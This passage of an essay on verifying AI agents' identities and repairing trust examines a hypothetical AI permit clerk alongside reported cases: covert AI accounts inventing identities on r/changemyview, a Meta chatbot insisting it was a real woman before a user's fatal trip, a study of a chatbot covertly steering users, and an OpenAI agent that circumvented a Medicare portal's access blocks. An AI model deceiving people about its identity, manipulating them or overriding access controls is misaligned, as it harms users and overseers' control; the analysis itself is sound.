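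The simplest aid is an identifier. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues proposed giving each running instance of an AI system, down to a single chat session, an ID linked to information about the system. They compare this to aircraft registration, which identifies one aircraft and also leads to information about every other aircraft of that type. People who encounter the system could use its ID to find out whether it has a safety certificate, whom to contact to shut it down, and what incidents have involved similar systems. If the invented clerk printed an ID on each refusal, an auditor could find the logs for that decision and the version that made it. Chan and colleagues think IDs are most warranted for systems that can have large effects, for example by moving money or contacting people.

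An identifier alone proves little, because a fraudster's agent could print the clerk's number on its own letters. A digital signature solves this problem. The signer keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public key. Anyone can use the public key to confirm that the holder of the secret key signed a statement and that nobody has altered it since. If the town signed a credential naming the clerk, its operator and its duties, a resident's software could detect an impostor before she paid it a fee.

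Signatures can also show that an agent has permission to act for someone. Tobin South and colleagues set out a design in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), which extends the protocols that already let people log in to one website with an account from another. Suppose a resident has her own AI agent file the porch application:

1. A service that knows the resident issues a signed token confirming who she is.
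2. A second token identifies her agent and describes it.
3. She authorises a third token, which connects the other two and lists what the agent may do, for example file one application and pay up to €200 before 30 June.
4. The permit clerk checks the signatures, the date and the limits, and confirms that she has not withdrawn the permission.

The limits must be precise enough for software to enforce. If she told her agent to "keep the cost reasonable", no one could tell from a token whether €190 was acceptable to her. South and colleagues therefore want to translate instructions in ordinary language into explicit access rules that people can audit afterwards.

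Each kind of evidence supports a limited conclusion:

| Evidence | What it can prove | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Which record a message refers to | That the agent in the record sent the message |
| Signed credential | That the holder of the operator's or host's key vouches for the agent | That the signer is honest, or that nobody stole the key |
| Signed record of the version | What the operator declared about the model and instructions on a given date | That this version handled the case |
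| Delegation token | That someone authorised certain actions until a certain date | That the person understood the risks, or that the agent used its authority well |
| Auditor's certificate | That an auditor tested a particular version | How the agent behaves in other cases, or after an update |

The gap in the third row matters most for an agent that holds its role for years. A software company could sign a statement that the clerk runs version 14 when a newer model is answering residents, perhaps by mistake. Some hardware can produce signed proof of the software it has loaded, which would close part of the gap. But many operators use a model over the internet and have no access to the machine it runs on, so the developer would have to supply the proof.

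Agent credentials can't reveal an agent whose operator wants it to pass as human. The operator will not present one, and a missing credential proves nothing as long as most people have no credential either. Some researchers have proposed credentials that let people prove they are human without giving their names. Requiring these would expose some hidden agents, but it would also exclude residents who could not or would not get one, which is a serious problem for a permit office that has to serve everybody.

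Standards for verifying an agent's identity are still at an early stage. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a concept paper on how existing methods of identifying and authorising software could apply to AI agents. The European Commission suggests in its guidelines, but does not require, that agents disclose their identity verifiably as far as feasible. It says signed statements of an agent's identity and authority could be stored in the EU's digital identity wallets or in the business wallets it has proposed. Communities need not wait for these measures. Wikipedia already gets much of the benefit from its rule that a bot's page must name the operator's account.

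A signature is also only as trustworthy as the signer, so even a flawless credential for Diella would not reassure a bidder who thinks Albania's government is corrupt.

None of this evidence shows that an agent will behave well, either. MJ Rathbun could have presented a valid credential, an accurate version record and a delegation from its operator, and still have published its attack on Scott Shambaugh. But Shambaugh would have known within minutes whom to ask to take it down.

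## Harms when trust rests on a false identity

An operator who wants an agent to pass as human will leave off labels and credentials that could identify it as an AI. People may then trust the agent because they believe it is human, and make decisions they otherwise wouldn't. This can also harm people who never dealt with the agent, as well as operators who disclose that their agents are AI.

### Four false beliefs

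A misrepresented identity is a false impression, created or left uncorrected, of what an agent is, what credentials it has or whom it serves. The amount of harm depends largely on what people decide because of it.

If an AI poses as human, people believe they are talking to someone who can understand their circumstances and feel ashamed of treating them badly. They rely on that belief when deciding how much to confide, how much affection to give, and whether to ask for a second opinion.

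An agent can admit to being an AI and still claim credentials or experiences it lacks. People who believe these claims misjudge how good their evidence is. If the invented permit clerk tells a resident that it is a chartered planner and has seen foundations like hers fail, she may dig deeper than necessary or skip the engineer she would otherwise have hired.

An agent can also hide whom it serves, even if everyone knows it is an AI. People then believe that its advice is meant to help them, and they don't discount it as they would a salesman's. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people in the United States asked a chatbot for advice without knowing that the researchers had told it to steer them towards a harmful belief. For example, it might recommend high-risk decisions to someone who asked about managing money. People who received no warning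 moved an average of 15.3 points towards the belief on a 100-point scale. Those who saw notices during the conversation about the chatbot's tactics and hidden aims moved only 3.3 points. However, the notices drew on the chatbot's own record of its plans, which members of the public would never see.

The last form is a human posing as an AI. In April 2025 US prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with defrauding investors by claiming that AI made purchases that contractors made by hand. According to the charges, investors put in money because they believed the technology worked. Users of such a service may also reveal more than they would to a person. The resident whose brother lives in the shed might mention him because she thinks she is dealing with a machine, and so reveal him to a temporary worker who lives on her street. If hidden staff wrote the clerk's decisions in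 its first year, that year's good record is no evidence of how well the AI that later replaces them will perform.

### The r/changemyview experiment

One research project combined several of these forms. On r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with about 3.8 million members, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a comment changes the poster's view, the poster gives its writer a "delta". The forum bans undisclosed AI content. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich ran AI accounts there without telling anyone. The moderators told members about the project on 26 April 2025 in *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025).

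The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports that the accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas. Their invented identities included a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, and a patient who had received poor care in a foreign hospital. Other accounts posed as doctors, lawyers or veterans, and one as a former surrogate mother.

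Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed the 1,532 comments in an archive that the moderators released. In 42.9% of them, the AI claimed a social, professional or personal identity in the first person. Only 3.9% appealed to formal training or professional expertise, so the accounts invented personal backgrounds more often than qualifications.

For some posts, the researchers had another model guess the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts, and then used the guesses to tailor the reply. The instructions they gave this model falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

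The researchers described their results in an anonymous draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), which never went through peer review. They commented on 1,061 posts and analysed the 478 that had not been deleted.

| Type of comment | Share that received a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Tailored to the poster | 18% | 13–25% |
| Based only on the post | 17% | 12–23% |
| Trained on the forum's successful comments | 9% | 5–14% |
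| Human comments | 3% | 2–3% |

Tailored comments were hardly more persuasive than those based only on the post, so the profiling that upset members most seems to have added little. The researchers also had no comparison group of accounts that admitted to being AI, or that argued without an invented life story, so the draft cannot show how much of the success came from deception. Leaving out more than half of the posts could have distorted the rates if people who deleted their posts differed from those who kept them. A delta also records only what a poster acknowledged that day, and the change of view may not last.

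The researchers contacted the moderators on 17 March, after finishing the study. The moderators filed an ethics complaint, waited for the university's answer, and then told the members. They asked for a public apology and a promise that researchers would in future get moderators' permission before interacting with users. They also asked the university to advise against publication.

The university's ethics commission replied that it had investigated carefully and issued the principal investigator a formal warning. It promised to consult communities before future experiments of this kind. But it had no power to stop publication, and it considered the risks minimal and the insights too important to suppress. According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the ethics committee had given the researchers nonbinding advice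 beforehand to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible, and comply fully with the platform's rules. Zurich's data protection commissioner told Swissinfo that the apparent profiling of users worried her, though she had not opened a formal investigation at that point.

Reddit responded more harshly. Its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The company banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands. The researchers then decided not to publish. According to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, they offered members a "full and deeply felt apology" and said they had permanently stopped using the data.

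### The researchers' defence

Before that apology, the researchers had told the moderators that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules. *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (Ho, 2025), a Washington Post report, gives their reasoning in more detail. Earlier studies of AI persuasion mostly used paid participants in artificial settings. People who have agreed to an experiment know that someone may try to persuade them, unlike the targets of a real manipulator.

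The researchers' point about method is sound. The moderators answered that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without deceiving anyone. That approach is more ethical, but it doesn't fully answer the researchers, because a copy cannot show how a poster would have reacted to a new comment.

*Towards Designing Social Interventions For Online Climate Change Denialism Discussions* (2025) describes a compromise that other researchers had made between disclosure and realism. The team wanted to talk to conspiracy theorists, who distrust scientists, and identified its accounts as research bots in their profiles but not in each post. It conceded that some people may not have noticed. The Zurich researchers could have accepted a similar loss of realism by labelling their accounts, although moderators might then have removed them.

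The researchers could also have asked for permission to use a kind of deception without revealing the details. A commenter on Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* suggested this, citing the philosopher Sissela Bok. In Bok's example, citizens can agree that their government should keep war plans secret without seeing the plans. Members of a forum could likewise vote on whether to allow covert experiments. The commenter expected them to refuse, but argued that expecting a refusal does not entitle researchers to skip asking for consent. The moderators confirmed that they would have refused.

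The researchers also thought they had done little harm. They noted that people on the forum ask others to challenge their views, and that a team member had checked every comment for harmful content. But that check let through a false claim to be a rape victim. The team evidently looked for harmful text and did not count a false identity as a harm.

People differed in how harshly they judged the researchers. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the project "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Logan MacGregor, a moderator, told Ho that he felt violated, but thought the researchers meant well and were right about the challenge AI poses. Angeliki Kerasidou, a bioethicist at Oxford, said that deception in research can be justified if its social value is high enough, and that researchers should engage with the communities they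 study. By that standard, the Zurich team showed that its question mattered, but did not show that answering it required denying members any say.

### What deceived people lose

One could still say that the posters got the counterarguments they wanted, and that an argument is no worse because a machine wrote it. If someone defends equal pay for teachers by pointing out that pay gaps cause resentment in schools, readers can judge the reasoning for themselves.

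This reply works for arguments but not for testimony. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes a comment in which an AI account claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter and to have "seen firsthand" the damage done by setting men against women. Readers who believed this had reason to give the comment weight, because a shelter worker knows things they do not. But the experience was invented, so a poster who changed their mind because of the comment relied on evidence that did not exist, even if their new opinion happens to be correct.

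People can also lose a relationship they thought was real. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, the study of romance scams, participants texted with two partners for a week, believing that both were people, though one was an AI. At the end, the 22 participants who completed the study trusted the AI more than the human partner, by a combined score from several standard questionnaires (*p* = 0.007). On the last day, each partner asked them to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of them, and the human partners persuaded 18%.

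These percentages amount to ten people who installed the AI partner's app and four who installed the human partner's. Everyone received both requests, so the strength of the evidence depends on how many participants installed both apps. If all four who installed the human partner's app also installed the AI's, an exact test gives *p* ≈ 0.03. If only three did, *p* rises to about 0.07. The two partners also recommended different apps, a puzzle game and a productivity tool, so some participants may have just preferred one of the apps.

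The experiment has other limits. Ten of the 32 participants withdrew before the end. The AI outperformed university staff who had six hours of training and chatted as part of their jobs, not experienced criminals. Participants came mostly from a university community and had to chat with each partner for at least 15 minutes a day, unlike victims of real scams. A free app is also a much smaller request than a transfer of savings. The results show that some people can come to trust a hidden AI more than a human stranger, but not how much money such an AI could obtain.

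The participants had consented to a study that withheld some information, and the researchers told them the truth as soon as it ended. Even so, one wrote afterward, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real." Once the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants could say which, but people outside a study may never be told.

In August 2025, Reuters investigated a far graver case, the death of Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old New Jersey man who had cognitive difficulties after a stroke. On Facebook Messenger he chatted with "Big sis Billie", a Meta chatbot that flirted with him, repeatedly assured him it was a real woman, and invited him to an address in New York. His family tried to stop him from going. In March 2025, while hurrying in the dark to catch a train, he fell and injured his head and neck. He died three days later.

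The chatbot contributed to the fall indirectly. He was on his way to the station because it had told him that a woman was waiting for him, and he believed it. According to Reuters, a notice at the top of the chat said that the messages were generated by AI, but the chatbot's first few texts pushed it out of view. Even a person who notices such a label may stop believing it if the agent keeps contradicting it, especially if the person is lonely or has trouble reasoning. Reuters also reported that Meta's internal standards did not forbid its chatbots to tell users that they were real people. Meta declined to comment on the death.

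An agent in a public office that misrepresented itself would usually harm people less than this, but people are less free to stop dealing with such an agent.

### How suspicion spreads to others

After the Reddit announcement, members had reason to wonder who else on the forum was an AI. People whose experiences resembled the invented ones probably had the most to lose. A real survivor of sexual assault who writes on r/changemyview now has readers who remember the fake one, and to be believed she may have to reveal more about herself than she would like.

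The researchers called their output negligible because the remaining accounts posted only 10 to 15 of the forum's 7,000 daily comments. But the rarer AI comments are, the larger the share of members' suspicions that will be wrong, as with ClueBot NG's reversions. Even if members became very good at detection, suspecting 90% of AI comments and only 1% of human ones, on a day with 15 AI comments they would suspect about 14 of those and about 70 human comments. More than four in five of their suspicions would fall on people.

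The researchers say in their draft that no member raised the possibility of AI. But Reddit's own systems hid the posts of 21 of the team's 34 initial accounts within two weeks.

*When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?* (Elmas, 2026) gives some idea of whom people suspect. It covers more than a million checks that members of the public made on Twitter accounts between 2020 and 2023 using Botometer, which estimates how likely an account is to be automated. The typical checked account was nearly four years old, about twice as old as the typical account on the platform, and had 591 followers compared with 154. Accounts with the automatically generated names that people associate with bots were hardly over-represented, at 9.6% compared with 8.8%. So people mostly checked established accounts that had recently been active.

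Accounts that attracted suspicion from many people had higher bot scores, and Twitter was more likely to suspend them. Checking an account is also private and does no harm by itself. But Elmas cites earlier research by Assenmacher, Fröhling and Wagner, who found that people increasingly discredit and dehumanise opponents in political arguments by publicly accusing them of being bots. When Botometer users vouched that an account was human, they typically wrote that it was their own and that they were a person. A modern AI agent could write the same thing. The data end in 2023, before convincing AI accounts were cheap and common.

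People can be hurt when others take them for bots. In *When Nobody Around Is Real* (2026), a study of reactions to a social network populated by AI, people described their distress at being accused of being bots. One of the Reddit discussions collected for *RealityTest* is about call-centre workers who are tired of customers mistaking them for AI.

The deception also harms the community where it takes place. Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether r/changemyview could still serve its purpose if members no longer trusted that they were talking to people. The forum works because its members are willing to let strangers change their minds. Another commenter on Retraction Watch wrote that if AI accounts became common, nothing online would persuade them any more. The evidence for this loss of trust is anecdotal so far, and some regular members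 may have carried on unbothered. But the university called the harm small after considering mainly the risk of trauma to individuals, while the moderators were also complaining about harm to the community.

Deception by one agent can also reduce trust in honest ones. Before and after their experiment, Smith and colleagues asked participants four questions about AI assistants in general, including whether they give competent advice and are honest about their aims. After one conversation with the manipulative chatbot, participants trusted AI assistants less on all four questions, whether or not they had seen warnings. Those who had seen warnings showed a larger drop in their belief that AI assistants have users' best interests in mind (d = −0.32).

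Smith and colleagues conclude that exposure to a manipulative agent eroded trust in AI, but their design cannot quite establish this. No comparison group talked to an honest chatbot, so some of the change could come from answering the same questions twice. The researchers also told everyone that the chatbot had been manipulative before asking the second set of questions, and this disclosure may have lowered trust more than the manipulation did. The disclosure matters less for public agents, because residents also usually learn of a deception when somebody tells them.

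Some of that lost trust may have been undeserved. One question was whether participants would act on an AI's advice without checking it, and people who now check more often may have a more accurate sense of how far to trust it. The loss is unfair to an honest agent only where people had trusted it about the right amount before. Suppose the next town has always labelled its AI clerk and published its audits. If a scandal over the first town's clerk leads the next town's residents to pay consultants to check sound decisions, they bear part of the cost of a deception that they and their town had no part in.

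### Whether good service makes up for concealment

Many deceptions never produce a victim like Wongbandue, and some produce mostly satisfied customers. An operator whose hidden agent has served people well might therefore argue:

1. People received the benefit they came for.
2. Their false belief about the agent cost them nothing.
3. So nobody was wronged.

Jill Watson is about the most favourable real case for this argument. In January 2016 Ashok Goel, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, added Jill as a teaching assistant on the discussion forum of his online course on artificial intelligence. The roughly 300 students did not know that Jill was a program built with IBM's Watson technology. Human assistants checked its answers at first, but by the end of March it was replying on its own to routine questions, such as those about deadlines, when its confidence in an answer was at least 97%.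 Goel told the students in late April. Georgia Tech reported that most were delighted and that one had wanted to nominate Jill for an award.

For most of these students, the second premise is close to true. A student who asks when an assignment is due needs the right date, and nothing important depends on whether a person supplies it. Jill claimed no hardship, gave no grades and asked for nothing. The false belief did some harm, since anyone who thanked Jill warmly or thought about nominating it for an award was directing gratitude at a program they took for a person. But that harm is small, and many people would find the surprise worth it.

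A person can be wronged without losing anything. The philosopher Arthur Ripstein imagines a stranger who lets himself into your house while you are out, naps in your bed on clean sheets he has brought, and leaves no trace. You are no worse off, but he had no right to be there. Someone who deceives you about his identity wrongs you in a similar way, because he decides for you what you may know about the person you are dealing with.

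A defender of Goel could reply that some harmless deceptions give the deceived person no grounds for complaint. Friends who plan a surprise party lie to the guest of honour, but if she enjoys surprises, they can reasonably guess that she would agree. Goel could have made a similar guess about students who had chosen to study AI. Their later delight is some evidence that he was right, though students may hesitate to complain to the professor who grades them.

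From the following autumn, Goel told students at the start that some of their assistants were AI, gave all the assistants pseudonyms, and let the students try to work out which were which. About half of them identified one of the two AI assistants, but only 16% identified the other, and some mistook human assistants for AI. The students now knew what kind of information he was withholding, which is the kind of consent the Retraction Watch reader had in mind. Goel could still study how well an AI passed for human, so the later courses weaken the case for the original concealment.

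The argument is much weaker for r/changemyview. Some posters did receive a useful challenge to their opinions, but the forum's rules already prohibited undisclosed AI, so nobody could reasonably guess that members would agree to an AI posing as a rape victim. The false belief also harmed posters who relied on invented testimony, because it changed how they weighed the evidence.

### Ten good years under a false name

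A permit clerk has more power over people than Jill Watson had. Suppose the invented town never told residents that its clerk was an AI, but listed it on the staff page as a planner named Emma Hart and signed that name to every decision. After ten years and 12,000 decisions, a journalist discovers that Emma Hart does not exist. The town replies, perhaps correctly, that the clerk was the best it ever had.

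The first premise holds for most applicants. A porch that Emma correctly approved is still lawful and useful. If she decided faster and made fewer mistakes than the people before her, residents had years of better service, whatever was discovered later.

The second premise is harder to maintain over 12,000 decisions. Suppose 1,200 of them were refusals, and 60 of those applicants would have asked for a human to look at their case if they had known that none had. If a planner would have made an exception for one in four of the 60, then 15 households went without a porch, a ramp or an extra room because they believed a human had already looked. The town's records need not show any of these cases as errors, since Emma applied the rule correctly each time. The town cannot identify the 15 households because they never asked for a review, so it was in no position to claim that the false belief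 did no harm.

Some applicants will also have confided in Emma, or held back a complaint because she seemed overworked. Others have been using her as an example of a good public servant. They have lost little they could claim damages for, but the town obtained their candour and sympathy under false pretences.

The record still has some value. Suppose independent auditors checked 600 of the 12,000 decisions at random and found no serious error. By the rule of thumb used earlier, her rate of serious error over the ten years was probably below 0.5%. That bound still holds, because a random sample measures how good the decisions were, whoever or whatever made them.

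People need to revise how they read the figure. A rate of 0.5% would allow up to 60 serious errors, and because an AI's errors tend to recur, all 60 might concern shared driveways. Auditors who thought a human planner had decided the cases would have had no reason to look for such a pattern. The town should look for one before it repeats the claim that she was its best clerk. The software company has also probably replaced the model several times under her name, which makes much of the record poor evidence of how the next application will be handled.

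Other parts of the record are also weaker evidence than they seemed. A low number of appeals is weak evidence of good decisions if people chose not to appeal because they thought a person had heard them. High satisfaction scores partly reflect how residents felt about Emma when they believed she was a real woman. Someone with the qualification Emma claimed needs to review any decision that relied on her supposed professional judgement, such as her opinion that a wall was safe to remove.

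The source of the evidence also matters. Officials who invented a planner for the staff page might have adjusted the audit too, so records that the town compiled alone now deserve some doubt. The discovery gives no reason to distrust evidence from people outside the deception, for example if a court upheld Emma's reading of the boundary rule or surveyors hired by neighbours confirmed her measurements.

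Whether the record still shows integrity depends partly on how the agent answered questions about who it was. The town gave it the false name and is to blame for that. But over ten years some residents surely asked Emma how long she had worked in planning, or whether they could meet her. If the logs show that the agent answered with invented details, then it would mislead residents when its instructions called for it. Anyone judging its fairness would then want to read the rest of those instructions, including any about whose applications to favour.

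## How trust is repaired or withdrawn

A town whose AI permit clerk misread a boundary rule can correct the error, test the clerk and show residents the results. The town that invented a planner named Emma Hart will find it harder to regain trust, because residents now have reason to doubt whatever it shows them. Misreading a rule is a failure of competence, which Mayer and his colleagues call ability, while inventing a planner is a failure of integrity. Experiments suggest that what repairs trust after one kind of failure may not work after the other.

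### Mistakes and dishonesty

Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004), in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, asked 200 students to play managers hiring a senior tax accountant. The students watched a videotaped interview in which a recruiter told the applicant that people at her last firm had accused her of understating a client's capital gains on a tax return. In some versions the accusation was that she had not known the tax code well enough, and in others that she had done it on purpose. She then either apologised and promised it would not happen again, or denied responsibility and blamed office politics.

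The apology generally worked better when she was accused of ignorance, and the denial worked better when she was accused of deliberate wrongdoing. The pattern appeared in how the students rated her integrity, whether they would hire her and how much responsibility they would give her, but not in how they rated her competence.

Kim and colleagues attribute this to how people interpret good and bad conduct. People take one excellent performance as a sign of skill, because an incompetent person could not have managed it, and they readily excuse a poor one. When they judge honesty, they give more weight to bad conduct. A dishonest person can behave well while someone is watching, so honest acts prove little, but a single embezzlement is enough for people to consider someone dishonest. Someone who apologises for deliberate wrongdoing therefore confirms their dishonesty and gets little credit for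 promising to improve.

These results don't make denial good advice for a guilty party. The recruiter had no proof of guilt. In a second experiment, students later saw evidence of guilt, and an apology served the applicant better than a denial. An agent's logs will often provide such evidence. The students were also judging a stranger, so the results may not apply to a clerk that residents have dealt with for years.

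The reasoning fits an AI clerk only in part. An AI clerk's mistakes tend to recur, so residents should take them more seriously than a human planner's. But they are easier to fix, since the software company can change the clerk and test it. If the clerk was dishonest because of its instructions, new instructions might fix that overnight too, but the people who wrote the old ones would still be in charge.

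### What machines' apologies have achieved

Recent work on machines suggests that demonstrated improvement repairs trust better than words do. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026), a study of chatbots that correct their own errors, summarises earlier experiments in which no apology, denial, explanation or promise fully restored trust after repeated failures. Showing people that a system had improved raised their trust above its original level. This trust could be too high if the system was not as good as people had first assumed.

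*Who's Sorry Now* (2025) compared routine, empathic and explanatory apologies from a chatbot. People broadly preferred the explanatory ones, but they disagreed about the right apology for invented facts. Every chatbot in the study apologised, so the study did not test whether apologising helped.

An explanation can also report a repair or deny fault. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) gives the scripts for a robot that went to the wrong room. In the long explanation, the robot blamed a smudge on its cameras and added that a staff member had cleaned the lens. People who found this reassuring may have been responding to the cleaning rather than the explanation. In the denial, the robot blamed the room information that someone had given it, which might be true in a real hospital or hotel. Similarly, if the invented clerk that refused a porch under an outdated code said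 "the town had not sent me the new rule," it would be denying fault and also explaining the error accurately.

Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether blaming an outside cause helps. In one by Bai and Chen, cited in *When Robots Say No* (2025), blaming an outside cause was the most effective explanation of a robot's navigation error. In others, cited in *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), robots that apologised and accepted blame did better than robots that denied it, and denial was sometimes worse than no response. A town should find out what caused the error and say so, rather than choose an explanation for its effect on trust.

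The most direct test of Kim's pattern with a robot came in 2019, when Sarah Sebo and colleagues had 82 people play a competitive game against a robot that broke a promise to them. The robot presented the breach as either a mistake or deliberate, then either apologised or denied it. Players were most likely to retaliate when the robot presented the breach as deliberate and denied it. Under Kim's pattern, denial should have helped in that case, but these players had experienced the breach themselves, while Kim's students had only heard an accusation.

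Promises are risky because the machine may break them, and *WSM-Aware HRI* reports that trust falls further after a broken promise than after a simpler attempt to repair trust fails. The timing of a repair also matters. In 2015, Paul Robinette, Ayanna Howard and Alan Wagner put 319 people through a simulated office evacuation. They found that a robot's apology or promise could restore trust if it came when the robot next asked people to follow it, but not straight after its mistake.

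Most of these encounters were short and had little at stake. None shows how someone who lost a season's building work because an agent refused her permit would respond to an apology from that agent.

### What an apology from an agent can show

If the clerk writes "I am so sorry", a resident learns almost nothing about how it will treat her next time. A model can produce those words after any complaint, and the agent that attacked the matplotlib maintainer apologised while leaving its attack online. It is also unclear whether the model feels any regret. The clerk can still usefully write that the refusal was wrong, that she had measured correctly, and why the error occurred, because she can check each of these statements.

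Companies face a similar problem, since they cannot feel remorse either. In the University of St. Thomas's *Why Saying "I'm Sorry" Isn't Good Enough*, a researcher on corporate apologies argues that a chief executive speaking for a firm need not show personal remorse for a wrong he did not directly cause, but the firm must take specific measures to restore trust. By the same reasoning, the town can apologise for its clerk without deciding what the clerk feels.

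Correcting the error helps the resident more than expressing regret does. If the town grants the permit and refunds her second fee, she has what it owed her, and the town has admitted the error at its own expense. But this does not show that the AI clerk will treat the next applicant correctly. To establish that, someone other than the software company has to test the clerk after it has been changed and report the results. Evidence that the clerk was repaired does not show that anyone has made amends to the people it harmed, because the company could repair it quietly and give them nothing.

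The resident also needs to know who answers for the failure. *From Micro-Cognition to Self-Construction* (2026), a review of psychological research on people and computers, treats clear responsibility as a precondition for effective repair and says that serious failures call for compensation and commitments with dates. The clerk cannot answer for the failure, just as TomWikiAssist could not. The town should name the official responsible for the remedy, and the company should say which part of the failure it was responsible for.

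### Forty wrongly refused residents

Suppose an update led the hypothetical clerk to measure the distance between a porch and the property boundary from the edge of the roof, although the building code requires measuring from the wall. Over the next year, the clerk refused 160 applications, including 40 that were lawful. A builder who had been refused permission for two porches finally compared the refusal letters with the code and called the planning office.

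The town should send all new boundary refusals to a human planner that day, and write within the week to everyone who has received one, even if it doesn't yet know the cause. The letter can say that the clerk may have misread the rule, that a planner is rechecking the case, and when to expect an answer. Some recipients will have been correctly refused and will be disappointed twice. That seems less harmful than letting someone cancel a builder while the town finishes its inquiry.

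Planners then reread all 160 refusals. They also need to find people whom the clerk advised not to apply, because those people aren't on any list of refusals. This may mean searching old conversations. If the town promised not to search them for violations, it should explain that this search has a different purpose and that nobody will use the results for enforcement. The town must also tell the software company at once, so that other towns using the same clerk can check their own refusals.

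Suppose 25 of the 40 can still build as they had planned, ten paid €300 each for new drawings, and five lost €2,000 each when their builders left. The town should pay the full €13,000, because it owed these people a correct decision, and then recover what it can from the company under their contract. Residents should not have to prove which organisation caused the error before they get their money. Some losses, such as a summer without a wheelchair ramp, will have no invoice, but the town can at least deal with those applications first.

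The 40 refusals came from one misreading, so they are closer to one fault than to 40, and the company can probably correct it quickly. Rerunning the 40 applications is a weak test of the correction, however, because all of them should be approved, and a clerk that approved everything would pass. Planners should write cases that the company has not seen, with overhanging roofs, corner plots and sloping ground, and a good share of these should deserve refusal.

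Before seeing any results, the town should publish the standard the clerk must meet. If the clerk decides 300 varied boundary cases without a serious error, the town can be 95% confident, by the rule of thumb used earlier, that the clerk's rate of serious errors on such cases is below 1%. The clerk could then draft real decisions for three months while a planner signs each one. After that, the town could let it approve simple porches on its own and have a planner read the refusals, which at 160 a year come to only about three a week.

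If the company had told the clerk to refuse doubtful cases to protect the company's own reputation, more accurate decisions would not be enough to restore trust, because the company could withdraw that instruction for the test and reinstate it later. The town would need to have access to the clerk's instructions at all times, publish them, and remove any contract terms that rewarded refusals. If the company would not agree, the town should find another operator.

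Any of the 40 who apply again should be able to choose a human planner. For those who stay with the clerk, the Robinette experiment suggests repeating the correction when they next apply, because that is when they have to decide whether to rely on the clerk.

### The Medicare portal and the cost of late notice

An incident in Australia in 2026 shows how delay can do more damage than the original failure. The agent held no public role. It was an internal OpenAI system that lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, and it was researching medical spending as part of a test. When the statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, blocked its access to some information, the agent got around the blocks and read non-public files. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that these included aggregate health statistics and internal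 file names, and that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June (19 June in Australia) | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI records the incident internally | 55 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 84 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of it | 93 |
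| 6 October | OpenAI appears before a parliamentary inquiry | 110 |

OpenAI knew for at least 29 days before it told anyone in the Australian government. It then wrote to an inbox for security tips from the public, where nobody noticed the message for almost 36 hours. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" and called the way it gave notice unacceptable, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. His deputy, Richard Marles, described the impact of the breach itself as relatively minor.

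The break-in was mainly evidence that OpenAI could not control its agent. The company's silence after August raised a question about its integrity, because by then it had information that the Australian government needed. OpenAI said it had spent the time "validating and investigating the facts". At the hearing, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised and said the company had learned "it is better to inform even with partial information". Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he agreed the breach might never have come to light without the company's email. OpenAI deserves some credit for sending it, but Australian officials also learned that they had depended on the company to tell them about the breach.

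According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, Kwon said the company now monitors training runs in real time, which had let it notify the state of New South Wales of another breach within 48 hours. Faster notice is better evidence of change than an apology, but this evidence came from the company, concerned one case, and involved a break-in by another agent.

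The government was slow too. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, based on documents a minister released on 23 November, shows that nine days passed between the email and the prime minister's office hearing of it. In that time a Services Australia official planned to seek OpenAI's agreement not to publish anything without mutual consent. The documents also complicate Marles's early assurance that the agent's contact with three other websites appeared "entirely normal", because the agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from one of them, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare.

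On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a government review. One is to "consider" mandatory, time-bound reporting of AI incidents. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the published review creates no such duty and sets no start date. The government plans a new regulator and is considering a criminal offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI model. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the federal police had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The government did not publish the review's findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), so Australians have to take its account of the incident largely on trust.

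Nobody seems to have measured Australians' trust in OpenAI before and after the announcement. The evidence that trust fell is what officials said and the controls they now want. The delay was not the only cause, since OpenAI had disclosed six other incidents about a week earlier. In Lai and colleagues' mathematical model, trust recovers less easily when one controversy feeds the next and memories fade slowly, and high initial trust does not guarantee recovery. The model is untested, but it suggests why a late notice is riskier for a company with several recent incidents.

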